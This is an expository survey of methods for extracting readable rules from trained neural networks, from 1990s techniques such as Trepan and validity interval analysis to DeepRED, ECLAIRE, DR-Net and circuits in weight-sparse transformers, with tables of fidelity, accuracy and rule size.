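A score of 0.3 means that the feature is right in 65% of cases, so the program gives it a weight of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The program then reduces the importance of the cases the feature got right, until the right and wrong cases count equally. On this new mixture the feature is no better than chance, so the program searches for another one that helps with the cases the first got wrong. Cross-validation on the training data determines when to stop.

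The result is a short list of features with weights, similar to the scoring systems that doctors use. Craven reports good accuracy on a variety of problems. But a weighted sum of single features and pairs cannot represent some functions that a network with hidden units can, such as the parity of three inputs.

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, wanted a method that works on networks as they are, and objected to requiring that people build networks with rule extraction in mind. That requirement would exclude most networks already in use, since their builders had hardly thought about rule extraction. It would also discourage distributed representations, which many researchers credit with helping networks predict new cases well.

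### Proving a rule about the whole network

Validity interval analysis tests a rule by assuming that it is wrong and looking for a contradiction. The test has four steps:

1. The program sets limits on the inputs that match the rule's conditions. It then assumes that the network predicts some other class, which limits the output.
2. It converts the limits on each unit's output into limits on the unit's total, by inverting the S-shaped function. The total is a weighted sum of the outputs in the layer before, so these limits also restrict that layer.
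3. It narrows the intervals one by one, working forwards and backwards through the network. For this it uses linear programming, a standard way to find the largest and smallest values that a weighted sum can take within such limits.
4. If no values satisfy all the limits, the assumption was impossible and the rule is proved.

A small example shows why working backwards helps. Let x lie between 0 and 1, let σ be the logistic function, and let two hidden units have the outputs

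h₁ = σ(10x − 5) and h₂ = σ(5 − 10x).

The output unit is on if h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 > 0. The two hidden outputs always add up to 1, so the output unit is always on.

Gallant's test works only forwards. Each hidden output can lie anywhere between 0.007 and 0.993, so the output unit's total could be anything from −0.49 to 1.49, and the test can't settle whether the output is on or off. Thrun's test assumes that the output is off, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.5. Since neither can be less than 0.007, neither can be more than 0.493. But h₁ is below one half only if x is less than 0.5, and h₂ only if x is more than 0.5. No x satisfies both conditions, so the output can never be off.

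The method doesn't need on/off units or hidden units with a meaning. It can also test whether one output is higher than all the others, which is how a network with several classes makes its prediction. Zhou classifies it as a black-box method because its rules link inputs directly to outputs, while Huynh classifies it as a unit-by-unit method. It uses the weights but doesn't produce rules for individual units.

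### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun tried the method on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. The arm stands on a table. A position is safe if the tip is above the table and unsafe if the arm would have to pass through the table.

To find rules, the program picks a random position and starts with a rule that covers only that position. It then widens the range allowed for each angle a little at a time and checks after each step that it can still prove the rule. Starting from joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, it arrived at this rule:

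if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then the position is safe.

The starting rule had ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each joint, and eight turned out to be unnecessary. The simplified rule covers 17.1% of all possible positions and is certain to match the network's prediction for every one of them.

The remaining positions were much harder to cover. Thrun writes that 11 rules on average were enough for more than half of the space, but his table gives lower figures:

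| Rules | Average share covered by one rule | Share covered by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

On either account, the first few rules provide most of the coverage. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, while each rule covers a box with straight sides, so the boxes must get smaller towards the boundary. The rules also overlap heavily. The combined volume of the 10,000 rules is 33.5 times that of the whole space, and a position covered by any rule is covered by about 40 on average.

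Thrun acknowledged that the method was slow because each test needed many rounds of linear programming, and that it could fail to prove a correct rule. He suggested taking candidate rules from another source, such as a decision tree trained on the same data, and using the method only to check them.

He also questioned whether any rule-extraction technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, because "neural networks are their own best description".

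### Learning a tree from the network's answers

The other way to treat the network as a whole is to query it. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. A program can give the network any case and learn rules from its predictions. They found this more efficient than searching.

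Soon afterwards, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan, a program that learns a decision tree in this way. It first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's predictions, since the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes. The tree begins as a single leaf that gives every case the same class, and the program repeatedly replaces a leaf with a new question.

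Trepan scores each leaf by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which it disagrees with the network, then replaces the leaf with the highest score. If 40% of cases reach one leaf and it disagrees with the network on 10% of them, its score is 0.04. If 10% of cases reach another leaf and it disagrees on half of them, its score is 0.05, so Trepan replaces the second leaf first. Trepan therefore adds each new question where it can improve fidelity most, and the user can stop the tree at any size. Craven had found this control over length lacking in earlier methods.

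Trepan's questions can be M-of-N conditions. It first finds the best question about a single feature. It then tries adding one condition at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, and continues as long as each change makes the question separate the classes better.

Ordinary decision-tree programs run short of data as the tree grows. With about 270 training cases and questions that split them evenly, a leaf four questions deep contains around 17 patients. Trepan generates extra cases that fit the answers along the path to the leaf and uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it based each question on at least 1,000 cases.

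These artificial cases have to be realistic, or the tree will describe how the network treats cases that never occur. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, using the frequencies in the training data, so it ignores links between features. In Lu and colleagues' data, for example, nobody who earned 75,000 or more received a commission, but Trepan could generate such a case. Trepan reduces this problem by recalculating the frequencies further down the tree when they differ significantly from those above. Once the tree has separated people who earn at least 75,000, the recalculated frequency of commissions among them is zero.

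This step stays fast because a feature may appear in only one M-of-N question on any path. Without that restriction, Craven explains, finding a case that fits all the answers could mean solving an NP-hard problem.

### How well the trees matched the networks

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four data sets, with trees of at most 15 questions. All the percentages are for new cases. A tree's size is the total number of conditions in its questions, so a 2-of-3 question counts as three.

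| Data | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 | Accuracy: Trepan | Fidelity: Trepan | Size: C4.5 | Size: Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 20.8 |

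Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every data set, and significantly so on all but the promoters data. Both programs produce decision trees, and they differ mainly in that Trepan learned from the network's answers, so using a network was worthwhile on these problems. On the heart disease data, Trepan's tree kept most of the network's advantage over C4.5 and was only slightly larger than C4.5's tree.

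Fidelity was less impressive, as the tree for promoters disagreed with the network on one new case in seven. A Trepan tree covers every case but sometimes disagrees with the network, whereas the rules for the robot arm always agree with the network but leave some positions uncovered.

A Trepan tree also describes only what the network predicts, not how its units arrive at the prediction. Huynh preferred to work with hidden units partly for this reason, arguing that black-box methods ignore the information in the weights and don't capture the network's internal representation. Craven suggested that Trepan could also describe a single hidden unit, or when several hidden units are on together. For a group of units that jointly represent one feature, a joint description might be more useful than a separate rule for each unit.

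Trepan needs only the network's answers, so it doesn't matter how the user trained the network or how many weights it has. Trepan can also describe a committee of networks, or a program that classifies each case by its most similar past cases.

### Trepan and MofN on the same networks

Craven compared Trepan directly with MofN, the weight-grouping method, on networks trained with soft weight-sharing. He had introduced this training for MofN, so if it favoured either method, it should have favoured MofN.

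| | NETtalk: MofN | NETtalk: Trepan | Promoters: MofN | Promoters: Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| References to features | 616.1 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

On NETtalk, the tree was about as faithful as the rules but contained less than an eighth as many references to features. On promoters, the tree and the rules were the same size, and the tree was more faithful. The difference in fidelity was statistically significant only on promoters.

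Craven also measured the size of the trees by converting them into separate rules, one for each path. The question at the top of a tree then appears in every rule, so the number of conditions rises to 337 for NETtalk and 218 for promoters. By this measure, Trepan still gave a much shorter description on NETtalk but a longer one on promoters. Craven considered the measure unfair to Trepan because a reader of the tree sees each question only once.

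Reading the weights therefore brought no advantage in fidelity on these two problems, even with training meant to make the weights easier to read. But two problems are a small sample, and Trepan was also an imperfect copy, disagreeing with the networks on about 8% of new cases.

### Later assessments of the field

The new methods didn't make rule extraction widely used. In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik wrote that after nearly a decade of active research, the technology had not had as much impact as it should have. They thought the need to understand complex models was greater than ever and that researchers were overlooking several important issues. Their criticism covered the whole field, not just methods based on reading weights.

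Zhou argued in 2004 that researchers had confused two goals. One is to use a network to find accurate, readable rules about the data, and the other is to understand the network itself. The standard criteria for judging rules included both accuracy and fidelity to the network, but when the network misclassifies a case, a rule cannot agree with both the network and the true answer. Zhou had met this problem with a method that could be set to give either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or the reverse.

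His solution was to ignore fidelity when the goal is to find rules about the data, and to ignore accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. In the second case, it is a bad sign if the rules are more accurate than the network, because they can't be showing how the network really works.

Under this distinction, the sparse-weight methods are best understood as ways of finding rules about data, because NeuroRule, Blasig's method and Ishikawa's method all changed the training, and their published results mostly concern accuracy. They therefore have to compete with programs that learn rules directly. Zhou said that if another technique is more accurate than a network on a given problem, one should use that technique instead. The main argument for NeuroRule over C4.5 was its shorter rule lists.

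In *Quo vadis?* (2010), Diederich, Tickle and Geva found that rule extraction had led to significant applications over two decades, but that data-mining tools generally did not include it and a commercial breakthrough still seemed some way off. The obstacles they named included a lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark data sets. These problems, too, affect every kind of rule extraction. Many of the experiments had used only a few hundred cases, such as 106 DNA sequences or 297 heart patients, so a difference of two or three percentage points may be due to chance. Diederich and colleagues saw promise in making extraction an interactive process with the user.

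Huynh's dissertation describes the results up to 2012 as "very limited" and gives large rule sets as an example. Researchers had concentrated on better ways to cluster the outputs of hidden units, richer kinds of rules, and networks with fewer weights. Huynh thought the distributed representations that ordinary training creates in the hidden layer were part of the problem, and that researchers had done relatively little to change them.

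## Rule extraction from deep networks

Almost all the networks in these early experiments had a single hidden layer. A deep network has several, and each layer combines features that the previous layer computed. Unit-by-unit extraction then needs a set of rules for each layer, and getting rules in terms of the inputs requires substituting each set into the next.

Substitution multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a class rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each condition has four rules about the previous layer that can make it true. Choosing one of the four for each condition gives 4³ = 64 combined rules. If each of the four has three conditions, the combined rules have up to nine. If each of those conditions also has four rules, the next substitution gives as many as 64 × 4⁹, or nearly 17 million. Many of these contradict themselves or repeat one another, but a program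 may have to generate them before it can delete them.

Errors also build up across layers, so rules that describe each layer well can still describe the whole network poorly. If the rules for each unit are wrong in 2% of cases, a rule with five conditions has at least one wrong input in up to 10% of cases. With another layer of five-condition rules underneath, the limit rises to 60%. The real figure is usually lower because errors often overlap or cancel.

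### DeepRED

Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* introduced DeepRED, which extends unit-by-unit extraction to any number of layers. The program records every unit's output on the training cases and works backwards from the prediction. It first uses C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the class from the outputs of the last hidden layer. Each condition in this tree compares a unit's output with a threshold, such as h₃ > 0.5. For each condition, DeepRED learns another tree that predicts whether it holds from the previous layer's outputs, and it repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it turns the trees into rules, substitutes each layer's rules into the next until the class is expressed in terms of the inputs, and deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

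DeepRED learns from the units' outputs instead of searching through combinations of weights, so its main obstacle is merging rules by substitution rather than a large fan-in. Zilke limited each run to 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory, and 65 of 141 runs failed. Every run that exceeded the memory limit did so while merging rules. One run produced 275,104 rules but ran out of time before the program could compare them all with the network.

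The results depended heavily on the problem:

- On a network that separated handwritten zeros from other digits, one DeepRED rule set had 120,426 conditions and a fidelity of 94%. A tree learned only from the network's answers reached about the same fidelity with eight conditions.
- On an artificial problem that involved comparing features with one another, DeepRED needed four rules with 12 conditions for a fidelity of 93%. The black-box tree needed 35 rules with 265 conditions for 92%.
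- On parity with eight inputs, DeepRED matched the network perfectly after seeing 150 of the 256 possible cases, while the black-box tree never did better than chance.

Zilke had built the parity network by hand, with at most two connections into each unit, so DeepRED only had to work out functions of two values. Its final list still had the full 128 rules with eight conditions each, because DeepRED discards the short rules between layers after the substitution.

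### Retraining for sparse connections and extreme outputs

DeepRED failed on parity when the network had the same layers but was fully connected and trained in the ordinary way. This led González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, to retrain deep networks before extracting rules from them. They worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Zilke had developed DeepRED.

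The experiments used twenty functions of 6 to 14 yes/no inputs, so the extracted rules could be compared with a known answer. Nineteen were random combinations of "and", "or" and "not", and the last was parity with eight inputs. Each network had three hidden layers and was trained on every possible case until it made no mistakes, so the accuracy of the extracted rules was also their fidelity to the original network.

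The retraining had two parts, which González and colleagues tested in combination and with pruning alone. Polarisation pushes the outputs of the hidden units, which range from −1 to 1, towards the two ends. If a is the average distance of a unit's output from zero, the penalty for that unit is

ρ · ln(ρ/a) + (1 − ρ) · ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − a)), with ρ = 0.99.

This is zero if a is 0.99 and about 0.31 if a is 0.7. The program gradually strengthens the penalty until the network starts to make mistakes.

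The program prunes the network by deleting one connection at a time and retraining. The deletion stands if accuracy recovers to within 1% of its original level. Otherwise the program restores the connection and never tries to delete it again. NeuroRule had chosen connections by the size of their weights, but this program starts with those whose neighbours are still mostly in place, to spread the deletions evenly.

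González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, lists the effects on each network. The averages over all twenty are:

| Network | Weights at zero | Average distance of hidden outputs from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.71 |
| Pruned | 91% | 0.47 |
| Polarised, then pruned | 57% | 0.88 |

Pruning alone moved the hidden units towards the middle of their range. González and colleagues think that each remaining unit had to carry more information, so describing it takes several thresholds. When they allowed only one threshold, at zero, the rules from the pruned networks became clearly less accurate, but the rules from networks that had been through both steps did not. Unit-by-unit extraction works best with few connections and with units that are either on or off, but in these networks, fewer connections meant units that were less clearly on or off,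 and vice versa.

Both kinds of retraining made the rules between layers much shorter. One of the functions was

(x₁ and x₃ and x₅) or (x₂ and not x₀ and not x₃ and not x₄ and not x₅).

DeepRED recovered the function correctly from both the original network and the polarised and pruned one. The rules for all the layers contained 43 conditions for the original network and 16 for the pruned one. After retraining, no rule for the first hidden layer mentioned more than two inputs. However, one unit in the second layer still represented both halves of the function. An output above 0.88 stood for the second half, and an output of −0.99 or less stood for the first.

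Retraining made little difference to fidelity when DeepRED could use every possible case, since DeepRED recovered almost all the functions to at least 95% either way. Retraining helped when data were scarce. With a quarter of the cases, the rules from pruned networks did better on the remaining cases than those from the original networks in 16 of 19 comparisons. The rules from pruned networks also beat C4.5, trained directly on the same quarter, on 16 of 20 functions.

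Parity remained a problem. Several runs exceeded the time limit, and the best rule set matched the network's output in only 90% of cases even when DeepRED could use all of them. When DeepRED could use only some of the cases, its rules did no better than chance on the rest. C4.5 chooses one test at a time, and no single input gives any information about whether the total is odd.

Craven objected that rules extracted after special training explain a different network from the original. The objection applies only partly to this study, because the retrained networks gave nearly the same answers as the originals on every possible input. Rules from inputs to outputs could therefore describe both, but the rules for the hidden layers describe only the retrained network. With real data, nobody can test every input, so the objection would still apply.

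### Avoiding the multiplication

DeepRED multiplies rules because it replaces each condition separately. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a program that replaces whole rules instead. ECLAIRE first learns rules that predict the network's answer from each hidden layer. For each of these rules, it finds the training cases that meet all the conditions, then learns rules that identify those cases directly from the inputs. If one rule leads to five input rules and another to seven, the total is twelve. The program pools the rules from all layers and predicts by a vote among them. Its running time grows as a fixed power of the amount of data, while DeepRED's can grow exponentially.

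The table compares ECLAIRE with an updated DeepRED and a black-box method that learns a decision tree from the network's outputs. Each cell gives the fidelity on new cases and the average number of rules.

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Black-box tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or, with eight irrelevant features | 88.1%; 9,150 | 91.4%; 87 | 53.0%; 1 |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 92.3%; 4,141 | 94.7%; 48 | 93.0%; 22 |
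| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%; 599 | 89.4%; 30 | 89.3%; 13 |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 81.0%; 5,143 | 87.4%; 396 | 85.4%; 58 |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 86.4%; 263 | 94.6%; 1,485 | 94.1%; 151 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 4.1%; 16,203 | 55.7%; 1,219 | 60.3%; 468 |

ECLAIRE was at least as faithful as DeepRED on every task and usually needed far fewer rules. But looking inside the network gave it a large advantage over the black-box tree only on the artificial problem, where the hidden layers had already combined the two relevant features. On the five real tasks, the tree had between a tenth and a half as many rules as ECLAIRE, and its fidelity was either higher or at most two percentage points lower. Craven had found much the same when he compared Trepan with MofN. ECLAIRE's final rules also link inputs directly to predictions, so they don't show what any hidden unit does.

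*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) aims to extract rules that match the network exactly. A network of ReLU units computes one weighted sum of its inputs as long as no unit switches between outputting zero and outputting its total. NN2Rules divides the possible inputs into regions where no unit switches and writes rules for each region.

They tested it on networks with only six and three hidden units. The table gives the number of rules for a positive prediction. The shorter list keeps only rules that apply to at least one training case.

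| Data | Exact list | Shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list | Its fidelity when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery applications | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

A network with only nine hidden units produced more than 12,000 rules. The list is this long partly because the method considers the features in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several narrower ones. The shorter lists, which leave out rules that no training case uses, have high fidelity overall, but on two of the data sets they match only about half of the network's mistakes. On the nursery data, dropping 38 of the 280 rules was enough to cause this. Someone who wants to find out why a network goes wrong may therefore need the unused rules too.

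### Searching for M-of-N rules one layer at a time

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) asked whether simple rules could describe even a single layer of a deep network. They described each unit in terms of the layer directly before it and took that layer's values from the network itself, so no errors carried over from earlier layers. They used M-of-N rules, as Towell and Shavlik had in MofN.

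Their program treats each unit in four steps:

1. It chooses the threshold on the unit's output that gives the most information about the network's prediction. The unit counts as "on" above this threshold.
2. For each incoming value, it chooses the threshold that best indicates whether the unit is on. If the connection has a negative weight, it uses the opposite condition.
3. It sorts the conditions by the absolute size of their weights. For every N, it considers only the N conditions with the largest weights, with every M from 1 to N.
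4. It tests all these rules on examples and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

With 128 inputs, the sorting leaves 8,256 rules to test, plus "always on" and "always off". Alexander and Mozer had used the same shortcut but compared weights, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare how the rule and the unit behave. The best M-of-N rule is always among those tested if the inputs can take every combination of values, but it may not be if the inputs are correlated.

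The loss of a rule R is

L(R) = E(R) + β · C(R),

where E is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how much complexity counts. To measure complexity, they imagine writing the rule out as conjunctive rules. An M-of-N rule becomes C(N, M) rules with M conditions each, or M · C(N, M) conditions in total. They take the logarithm of this number and divide it by the logarithm of the largest total possible with the same number of inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1.

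For example, they extracted three rules for a unit in the first layer of a network that recognises items of clothing in the Fashion MNIST data set. The unit's 25 inputs are the pixels of a 5 × 5 patch. The last three columns show the loss calculated from the formula for different values of β.

| Rule | Error | Complexity | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
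| 3 of 4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | **0.13** |

(The paper prints these errors with percent signs. They are almost certainly fractions, so 0.025 means 2.5%, because 0.025% of the 1,000 images used to evaluate this network would be a quarter of an image.)

### Simple final layers and difficult inner ones

The main tests used convolutional networks, whose first layers apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. The last layer has one unit for each class and turns their totals into probabilities. For this layer, the program found accurate rules:

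| Data | Inputs to the final layer | Complexity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 128 | 0.70 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,024 | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

On the digits, a small penalty made the rules much simpler, reducing their complexity from 0.70 to 0.06. With 128 inputs, 0.70 corresponds to a rule such as "at least 45 of 90", and 0.06 to one such as "at least 3 of 9". The simpler rules agreed with the network in only 0.9 percentage points fewer cases. The length of a rule with a given complexity depends on the network's number of inputs. With the 1,024 inputs of the clothing network, 0.06 corresponds to a rule such as "at least 30 of 60".

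The fidelity figures also make the rules look more accurate than they are, because each rule covers only one of the ten digits. A rule that never predicted its digit would still agree with that digit's unit in about 90% of cases. If each of the ten rules is wrong on a different 1.3% of images, at least one rule is wrong on 13% of images.

The inner layers were harder to describe with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared three digit networks with the same layout. In the two trained in the usual way, one with ReLU units and one with hyperbolic tangent units, the third layer was the hardest, and even the most complex rules for it left considerable error. They think many inputs to this layer were too weak individually to be included in a rule but strong enough together to change the result. For the first three layers, the rules were simpler in the hyperbolic tangent network than in the ReLU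 network, with about the same minimum error.

The third network was an exception. Its first three layers came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input without being told the classes. Odense and d'Avila Garcez then trained a final layer to recognise the digits. The inner layers were generally easier to describe than those of the other networks, but no rule of any complexity described the final layer accurately. They did not determine why, but one possibility is that ordinary training shapes the last hidden layer so that a few units are enough to identify each class, while nothing in an autoencoder's training encourages this. The paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the successes, which contradicts the result for the final layer.

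A different type of rule might have worked better on the inner layers. To check this, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search on small networks with CORELS, a program that finds optimal lists of conjunctive rules. At similar complexity, the CORELS rules were at most about three percentage points more faithful to the networks. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units that recognised DNA promoters, so its gain on the large networks is unknown. Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rules may be unable to explain the internal logic of networks in general, but can be useful for some parts.

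Even a good rule for the final layer explains only the network's last step. "At least 3 of these 9 units" means little to a reader who doesn't know what the nine units detect, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest using other methods to find that out. In a preliminary test, they altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them. Replacing the final layer with rules corrected 376. This may help make a classifier more robust, but it also means the rules disagreed with the network on more than a third of these images.

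### Networks made of rules

Another way to avoid the difficulties of extraction is to build a network whose units are rules from the start. KBANN's units began as rules, but training could turn them into something else. In the Decision Rules Network (DR-Net), which Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, introduced, each unit in the first layer remains a conjunctive rule throughout training. Its total is

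w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1,

and it comes on only if this equals exactly 1. With weights of 2, 0.5, −1 and 0, the total is

2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₃ − 1.5.

This is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are yes and x₃ is no, and at most 0.5 otherwise, so the unit represents the rule "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃". A single output unit turns on if any of the selected rules applies. The whole network is therefore a list of conjunctive rules, and extracting them requires no search.

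The sizes of the weights don't affect the rule, only their signs. A weight of 0.001 adds a condition just as a weight of 2 does, so only weights of exactly zero make a rule shorter. Qiao and colleagues therefore give each connection a switch and train the probability that it is open. If rⱼ is the probability that the network keeps rule j, and cᵢⱼ the probability that the rule includes feature i, the penalty is

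(1/m) · Σⱼ rⱼ · (1 + Σᵢ cᵢⱼ),

where m is the number of rule units. A rule with three conditions that the network is certain to keep adds 4/m. The penalty thus counts rules and conditions, which is what a reader cares about, whereas the older penalties counted or shrank weights and only indirectly shortened the rules. Training alternates between improving the rules and choosing which of them to keep.

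The table compares DR-Net with RIPPER, a rule-learning program from 1995, and with an ordinary six-layer network. Size is the number of rules plus the number of conditions.

| Data | DR-Net: accuracy | DR-Net: size | RIPPER: accuracy | RIPPER: size | Ordinary network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 84.4% | 109.4 | 82.2% | 189.4 | 87.1% |
| Income | 83.0% | 86.0 | 81.7% | 117.6 | 84.3% |
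| Credit risk | 69.7% | 13.8 | 69.7% | 72.8 | 70.6% |

Judging by the average rule lengths, DR-Net used about 18 rules for the telescope signals, six for income and two for credit risk. The income rules had between 13 and 14 conditions on average. DR-Net was also the most accurate rule learner on a fourth data set, on house prices. But a newer program that selects rules by mathematical optimisation came within about one percentage point of DR-Net's accuracy on the three data sets in the table, and on credit risk its rules had an average size of only 3.4.

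DR-Net replaces an ordinary network rather than explaining one. Qiao and colleagues trained it on the true answers, so its rules don't show how the six-layer network in the table makes its predictions. The rules match DR-Net perfectly because they are the network itself, but DR-Net gives up the intermediate features that make deep networks compact. The 50 rule units it had in these experiments would be too few even for parity with eight inputs.

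## Language models trained with most weights at zero

DR-Net makes every unit a rule, which is a severe restriction. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a milder one that limits only the connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while holding almost all the weights at zero.

They were trying to prevent superposition, a modern name for one kind of distributed representation, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. If each unit has only a few connections, spreading a concept over many units uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere. For each of several simple tasks, they then looked for the circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to carry out the task.

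### The parts of a transformer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token in the text. Most of Gao and colleagues' models have 2,048 of these numbers, or channels, per token. Each layer reads some channels, performs a computation on them and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's channels into a probability for every possible next token.

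The models have two kinds of layer. An MLP layer is much like the hidden layer of an older network, with neurons that each compute a weighted sum of one token's channels. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads computes a "query" for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" for that token and every earlier one. Multiplying the query by a token's key gives that token's score. The head turns the scores into shares that are proportional to e^score and add up to 1, then outputs the average of the values weighted by these shares. If one token has a score of 5 and ten others have a score of 0, the first token's share is e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94%, so the output is mostly that token's value.

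### Keeping only the largest weights

After each ordinary training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It starts with a dense network and lowers the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. The program still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a zeroed weight can return if it becomes larger than one that was kept. The program also allows only a quarter of the values passing between the parts of each layer to be non-zero at once.

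This procedure has no penalty strength λ to set, because the user chooses the number of non-zero weights directly. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on that number. It gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity, and when the penalty was strong, it often set all the weights to zero, as an excessive λ had done in the 1990s.

### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

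A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is either a neuron, one number in a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The search works as follows:

1. The program gives every node a switch, controlled by an adjustable number. If the switch is off, the node's output stays fixed at its average over the training text, whatever the input. This is known as mean ablation.
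2. It adjusts the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a cost for every node that is on. A switch has no slope, so the program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.
3. It then selects the number of nodes that gives a loss of exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues measured circuit size by the number of edges, averaged over the tasks. Each circuit is sufficient for its task by construction, since the model still does the task with everything else frozen. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, they froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, and performance on the tasks dropped severely.

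### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and nine edges. The model reads code such as *print("hello* and has to produce the matching quote. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes four steps:

1. The opening token writes to one channel if it contains a single quote and to another if it contains a double quote.
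2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other gives the type: positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the opening quote gets the highest score wherever it is in the text.
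4. The head copies the type to the last token. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other edges can matter in other contexts, and some of the nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for any other token, the average over ten tokens is 0.1 for a simple list and 0.2 for a list inside a list, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a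 simple list.

The full model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when the researchers put unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. These successful predictions on new inputs are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit is.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day for each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

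### Sixteen times smaller, and far more expensive

Circuits pruned from the sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as circuits pruned from dense models that predicted the training text equally well. The ratio was about the same whatever accuracy the circuits had to reach.

Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because the connections could be spread over more units. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger, just as it had lengthened Liu and colleagues' rules on the mushroom data.

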